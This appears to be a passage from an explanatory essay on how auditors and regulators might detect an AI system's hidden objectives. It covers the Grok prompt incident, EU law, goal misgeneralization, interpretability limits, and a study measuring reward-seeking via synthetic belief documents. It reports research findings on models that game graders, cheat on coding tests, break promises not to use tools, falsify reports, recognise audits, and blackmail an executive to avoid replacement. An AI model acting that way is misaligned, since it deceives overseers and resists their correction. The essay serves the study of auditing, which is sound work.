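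The following month, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that early on 14 May somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. If that account is right, training did not cause the behaviour. An auditor who compared Grok's replies before and after that morning and inferred a new reward for discussing South Africa would have been wrong, however many replies they collected.

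The outputs suggested an instruction more than a gradual drift in training, because the behaviour started abruptly, concerned one subject and appeared whatever the user had asked. An auditor could have tested the model for the same behaviour through xAI's developer interface, where customers supply their own instructions. Normal answers there would have suggested that the cause was the prompt or some other part of the bot's software, although a company can also replace the model behind one product without changing the other.

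xAI responded by publishing its prompts. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, now under the name SpaceXAI, lists prompts for both the Grok assistant and the bot on X. Publication is useful for accusations about anxiety, since an instruction to "stress the dangers" would be easy to spot. The published text is still only the company's statement of what the bot receives. Outsiders can check it by giving the model that text and comparing its answers with the live bot's. A persistent difference would suggest that something else in the software is affecting the replies.

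### How much access an auditor needs

In each of these cases, the evidence about objectives came from records that no query could have retrieved. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to such material, including documentation, code, training data and internal test results. They argue that it lets auditors trace a fault to a decision and judge whether the developer acted responsibly. An auditor limited to queries also cannot study the parts of a system separately, and so cannot tell whether an input filter, an output filter or the model itself is responsible for an answer. The Grok episode is an example of what this limitation can hide.

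Their other main objection is that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule it out without further assumptions. They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. Even after thousands of even-handed answers, the next user could get a slanted one. Showing that the model's internal activity does not encode whether a user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence of even-handedness.

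Cen and Alur, by contrast, argue that training data, training procedures and a model's design do not show how the system in use behaves, because each is compatible with many different finished systems. For example, Facebook's point values do not show how many angry posts a given user saw. Querying the finished system avoids this problem. It also lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, repeat the same test after a redesign, and work without access to trade secrets.

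Cen and Alur add that a company's employees can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas tests of an AI system are guaranteed to reflect its behaviour in practice. The second claim was already too strong, because a developer can adjust outputs on known tests, and it is harder to defend now that models sometimes recognise an audit.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur propose black-box access as a minimum but accept that it is not always enough. They cite Facebook's weighting of reactions as a choice that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have challenged. Casper and colleagues would keep using queries, but want deeper access by default whenever the scrutiny is meant to be rigorous, while Cen and Alur would add access only where a particular test requires it. Black-box access is usually sufficient for the disparity claim. The Facebook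 and ChatGPT cases favour Casper and colleagues on the objective claim, although the early white-box tools in AuditBench showed that deeper access does not guarantee better answers.

Companies often object that such access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

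Cen and Alur's most useful contribution to the dispute may be their treatment of the burden of proof. They describe an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. The verdict on the same outputs can therefore depend on what the law presumes. Suppose a regulator forbids any feed in which λ, the weight on anxiety relative to engagement, is above 0.05. An audit estimates λ at 0.04, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.06. Because that range extends above the limit, the audit proves neither compliance nor a violation, and the company is cleared only if the law presumes that it complies.

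The presumption also affects what companies disclose, because a company has little reason to reduce doubt that works in its favor. If it must prove its compliance, it has a strong reason to hand over its forecasts and weights.

### What European law can compel

The European Union's Digital Services Act helps regulators overcome this problem for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems if the European Commission or the responsible national regulator asks. During an inspection, the Commission can demand access to algorithms and business records. As Cen and Alur note, the Act also requires yearly independent audits, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

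The public gets less information. Platforms must describe the main parameters of their rankings in their terms and conditions, and the largest must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Auditors can use that version as a baseline.

Researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status and then request internal data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, they may seek, for example, records of what individual users saw and the results of companies' own experiments. An experiment in which a platform switched off its ranking for some users would be far better evidence for the causal claim than sock-puppet accounts. But a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and platforms must explain their ranking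 systems to regulators but not to researchers.

The Commission has used several of these powers on recommender systems. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok which parameters their systems used and how these contributed to risks, including risks to mental wellbeing. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and to preserve records of later changes. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and in January 2026 it extended its investigation to X's switch to Grok-based ranking. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing personalised recommendations among other features. None of these announcements disclosed a ranking formula, so the regulator may learn whether the objective claim is true long before the public does, and the public may never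 find out.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring direct disclosure of objectives. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation that covers "what the model is designed to optimise for" and give it to the Commission on request. Some open-source models are exempt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines and to evaluate models itself, if necessary with access to source code. For high-risk uses such as hiring, national authorities can demand source code only after documents and tests have proved insufficient, a sequence Cen and Alur would probably support. Ordinary social media feeds are not on the high-risk list, and the Act does not give independent researchers an equivalent of vetted access.

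A regulator may learn very little from an accurate statement of what a system is designed to optimise for. In 2018 Facebook could truthfully have said that it was optimising for "meaningful social interactions". The regulator would have had to ask for the point values to learn that an angry-face reaction counted five times as much as a like.

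## What the training objective and the model's internals would settle

Suppose the company gives the regulator its complete training objective, which has no term for anxiety. The regulator would then know that the training objective doesn't include anxiety, but not whether the model learned an objective that does.

Suppose a chatbot's training reward is the score human raters give its answers. On health questions, answers with a stark warning average 7.4 out of 10 and equally accurate calm answers average 7.0, because raters take the warning as a sign of care. Training will make stark warnings more common, although nobody wrote a reward for them. An auditor who had the ratings could discover this incentive by comparing the two averages. But the ratings would not show whether the chatbot had learned to please raters or to sound alarmed, since either goal would have produced much the same answers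 in training.

### A reward for coins

The agent mentioned earlier, which ignored a moved coin and went to its old place, is the standard example of a system learning the wrong goal from a correct objective. Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained it on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies on its way to a coin, which in training was always next to the wall at the right end. Anyone who read the training objective would have found a reward for coins and no mention of walls.

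Counting successes can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent got the coin in 59% of levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, presumably because the coin was often on the way, so the agent's success rate doesn't show that it was usually looking for coins. Its small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Di Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

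More varied training largely fixes the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level, which was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. An auditor should therefore ask for the training data as well as the objective. If alarming answers always earned more than calm ones in training, the auditor cannot tell from the records whether the system learned to pursue alarm or reward. If the data contained many cases like posts P and Q, in which the calm option earned more, a system that pursued alarm would have lost reward, so it is less likely to have learned that goal.

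### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Varied data does not help with every unintended goal. During training, an automated process called a grader often scores a language model's answers. A model that aims at whatever the grader rewards will do well on any training data, however varied. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, calls this tendency reward-seeking and presents a way to detect it.

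The researchers change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. To change a belief, they train a copy of the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers from a world in which the belief is true. They don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not believe it or might recognise a test. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, never how an AI behaves, because the model could imitate a described behaviour without caring about the reward.

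An early version of the method changed beliefs about one party at a time, and it failed. One test model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional EU law requiring a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy learns that the grader wants a behaviour and that users, say, want the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

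(rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and users do not) − (rate when users want it and the grader does not).

A positive result means that the model's outputs favor the grader's position. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds first, because a model with a rate near 0% or 100% can otherwise appear insensitive when its rate just has little room to rise or fall.

They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks with a harmless choice between two ways of building a list, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, it found that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model and to the original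 gpt-oss-120b already leaning toward the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but an auditor who did not already know whom the model was trained to please would have got it wrong.

They then studied versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, saved at four points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style influenced the model more as training went on, although the increase was much clearer on some tasks than on others. As controls, they used conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership or leadership against the fictional EU law. The gaps in these conflicts changed comparatively little, whereas they should have grown too if the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

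The most striking results come from a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 runs. The last column is calculated from these rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
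|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so 87% is roughly its normal rate. Learning that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change, which would make sense if this version already expected a reward for completing tasks. For the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made promises more prominent in general. This possible general effect is a good reason to rely on the gap between two copies rather than on either rate alone. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify official reports, the gap was also larger for the late version than for the earlier one.

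As a check on models they had not trained themselves, Højmark and colleagues used two from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

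These results cover one training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the public o3. Retraining creates a new model, and the researchers did not broadly check whether the documents had changed anything besides the intended beliefs. They adjusted their method many times before it worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, an auditor could not easily tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had not learned the intended beliefs. One party's documents might be more persuasive than another's, which could distort any single gap. This difference would not explain why the gap grew between two versions of o3 trained on the same documents, so the growth is the more reliable finding.

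### A proposed test for alarm

The same design could be adapted to test whether a chatbot favours alarm for its own sake or because it expects alarm to earn reward. None of the studies described here has tried this.

The auditor would train three copies of the chatbot, each on different documents. In the first copy's documents, graders give higher scores to alarming answers about health and safety, while users prefer calm ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences, and in the third copy's documents both groups prefer calm answers. All three copies would then answer the same few hundred questions about topics like a new virus or a contaminated water supply. Raters who did not know which copy wrote an answer would judge whether it was more alarming than the facts justified. The table gives the expected share of alarming answers for four kinds of chatbot.

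| What the copy learned | Seeks reward | Serves users | Pleases either party | Favours alarm itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader wants alarm, users want calm | High | Low | High | High |
| Grader wants calm, users want alarm | Low | High | High | High |
| Both want calm | Low | Low | Low | High |

The copy in the last row is an addition to Højmark and colleagues' design. Without it, a chatbot that gave alarming answers whenever anyone wanted them would look the same as one that favoured alarm for its own sake.

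A high share in all three copies could still have several explanations. The chatbot might have a fixed habit of dramatic phrasing that serves no goal, or it might have ignored the documents. It might also give strong warnings because it expects them to protect people, in which case the auditor could confuse what it believes with what it values. To test this last possibility, the auditor could train another copy on documents reporting that alarming warnings make people less likely to take precautions. If that copy then gave calmer warnings, the expected benefit to users was probably at least part of the reason for the alarm.

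The auditor should first check that the new beliefs have taken hold. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses eight kinds of test for this, including multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that the belief should affect, and debates that challenge it. The auditor should also run the whole procedure on chatbots trained to fit each column of the table, and on an ordinary chatbot. The auditor could retrain a further copy on documents about an irrelevant topic, such as punctuation, to show how much alarm the retraining itself adds or removes.

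All this requires permission to retrain the model, which an outsider who can only chat with it does not have. It also requires a system that learns from text, which excludes conventional feed rankers because they cannot learn from a memo describing what their grader rewards.

### Looking for fear inside a model

White-box methods might answer the question more directly. In AuditBench, the early white-box tools were no better than the best black-box ones at discovering an unknown behaviour, but an auditor who already suspects a bias toward anxiety knows what to look for.

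In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each emotion without using the emotion's name. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is called a direction, a pattern of activity whose strength researchers can measure in any other text. The directions for fear and anxiety were similar.

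These directions respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that they had taken Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" direction was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the messages differed by a single digit.

A strong reading on a model's fear direction does not show whose fear the model is representing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion directions for users, fictional characters and itself, and that these directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. An auditor who finds the fear direction active during a conversation about a flood might be seeing the model accurately represent a user's fear just before it replies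 calmly.

To find out whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers add it to the internal activity or subtract it, a technique called steering. In a test scenario where an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, the model did so 22% of the time. Adding the direction for "desperate" raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. In a set of impossible programming tasks, adding the same direction made the model cheat far more often, sometimes in perfectly composed prose. An auditor who only rated the emotion expressed in the text would miss an influence like that. (Psychologists may object to calling these states emotions at all, and Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares the claim with what is known about emotions in living things. The auditor only needs to know whether they change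 decisions.)

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether fear affects judgments of danger, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify unsafe buildings in photographs taken after an earthquake. Zhou derived a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, excluding any that showed damaged buildings or disasters. Adding this direction while the model assessed 65 buildings raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. When Zhou subtracted the direction, the model flagged no buildings. A happiness direction and a random direction of the same size had no significant effect.

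The model had not become better at recognising damage. Zhou separates the ability to tell unsafe buildings from others, *d*′, from the amount of evidence the model requires before it calls a building unsafe, *c*. If *H* is the share of unsafe buildings flagged, *F* is the share of other buildings wrongly flagged, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

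Adding fear lowered *c* from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model flagged buildings on much less evidence, and *d*′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. These values imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 28 other buildings, up from none. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test used only 65 buildings and one small model.

Zhou's experiment suggests that finding a fear direction in a model is not good evidence of an alarmist bias. Without steering, the model missed almost three-quarters of the unsafe buildings, so it raised too few alarms. Other models that normally raise too few may well have a direction that can make them raise more. If warnings dropped after an auditor suppressed the direction, that would not prove the warnings had been excessive, because correct warnings also disappeared in the experiment.

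An auditor would learn more by changing the anxiety reading while holding other internal quantities fixed. Of the two rankers that produced identical feeds, the first overestimates engagement by 0.6 points for each point of anxiety, and the second gives anxiety a weight of 0.6. Both would give a score of 8.6 to a post with a true engagement of 5 and an anxiety score of 6. The first ranker's forecast already includes the extra 3.6 points, while the second ranker adds them after making its forecast. If the auditor froze the forecast and set the internal anxiety reading to zero, the first ranker's score would stay at 8.6 and the second's would fall to 5. This would settle the objective claim for such a system, provided the auditor had correctly identified which internal activity was the forecast and which was the anxiety reading.

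### How many explanations fit one network

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. To work out the algorithm inside a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that produces the behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for circuits single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

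They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in a circuit could stand for about 536 different combinations of logical steps. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation either, because both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. When they repeated the experiment with other simple functions and enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But none of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow the explanations to one.

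Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. This view suits a company that only wants to make its chatbot calmer, since it can use any internal change that does so without causing other damage, but it suits an accuser much less well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and still be wrong about the real target. "It promotes replies" and "it promotes alarm" may both pass every test on ordinary posts, and the claim about the system's objective depends on which is right.

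Some explanations of the same model differ without conflicting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that explanations cannot be unique because they depend on the chosen level of detail. For example, "It favours posts that get replies" and "it multiplies the predicted chance of a reply by 13.5" can both be true of the same ranker. Méloux and colleagues, however, counted only explanations that share a level of detail and contradict each other about what the algorithm is or where in the model it is located.

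The problem gets far worse when analysts have too much freedom in matching an algorithm to a network. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), if analysts may use any mathematical translation between the two, then under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network. The paper's experiments found near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights, so an auditor with that much freedom could find an anxiety objective in a network that had never been trained. Allowing only simple translations, such as the directions that Sofroniew and colleagues used, prevents this but assumes that the network stores the concept in a simple form.

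Further interventions can rule out some rival accounts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone reproduces every output, so someone who prefers small circuits would reject the correct account, which includes both. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 reveals the mistake, because the real network still outputs 1 through B, whereas a circuit containing only A would output 0.

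A feed could have the same structure. If a ranker promotes any post with either a high forecast of replies or a high anxiety reading, it will still promote an alarming post with a high reply forecast after the anxiety reading is suppressed. An auditor who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the ranker is not biased toward anxiety. The auditor would need to suppress each part separately and then both together.

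Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from a simpler question about the intermediate step. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. If an auditor identified a dozen neurons as the model's fear of floods, someone else could contradict that claim by getting the same effect from other neurons.

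In another of Yavuz's experiments, switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activity was nearly the same whatever the question. An auditor who switches off supposed anxiety neurons and gets fewer warnings should therefore, as a control, also try replacing their activity with values recorded on calm texts and on other alarming ones. If only switching them off has an effect, the neurons may serve a function the model uses on every input.

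Another problem with steering is that many different directions change a model's behaviour in the same way, according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). The change alone therefore does not show what any of them represents. Zhou's comparisons with happiness and random directions show that not every direction makes the model flag more buildings, but they do not show that the effective one means "fear" rather than, say, "something is wrong here".

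Regulators would have to decide how much weight to give circuit evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that companies file with a regulator, and finds that the circuit evidence changes when analysts make different but equally defensible choices. The resulting circuits functioned differently, so they were not just alternative descriptions of one mechanism. A company could file a circuit labelled "usefulness" while its critics present another labelled "alarm".

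*Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind such causal claims. Researchers who overwrite a model's internal activity, for example, assume that the parts they chose include every route by which the cause operates, and that the intervention does not activate a normally dormant route. They also assume that the behaviour they measure reflects the property they care about, which a count of frightening words might not. A regulator could require both sides to register these assumptions, the parts they will alter and the values they will substitute before either examines the model's internals.
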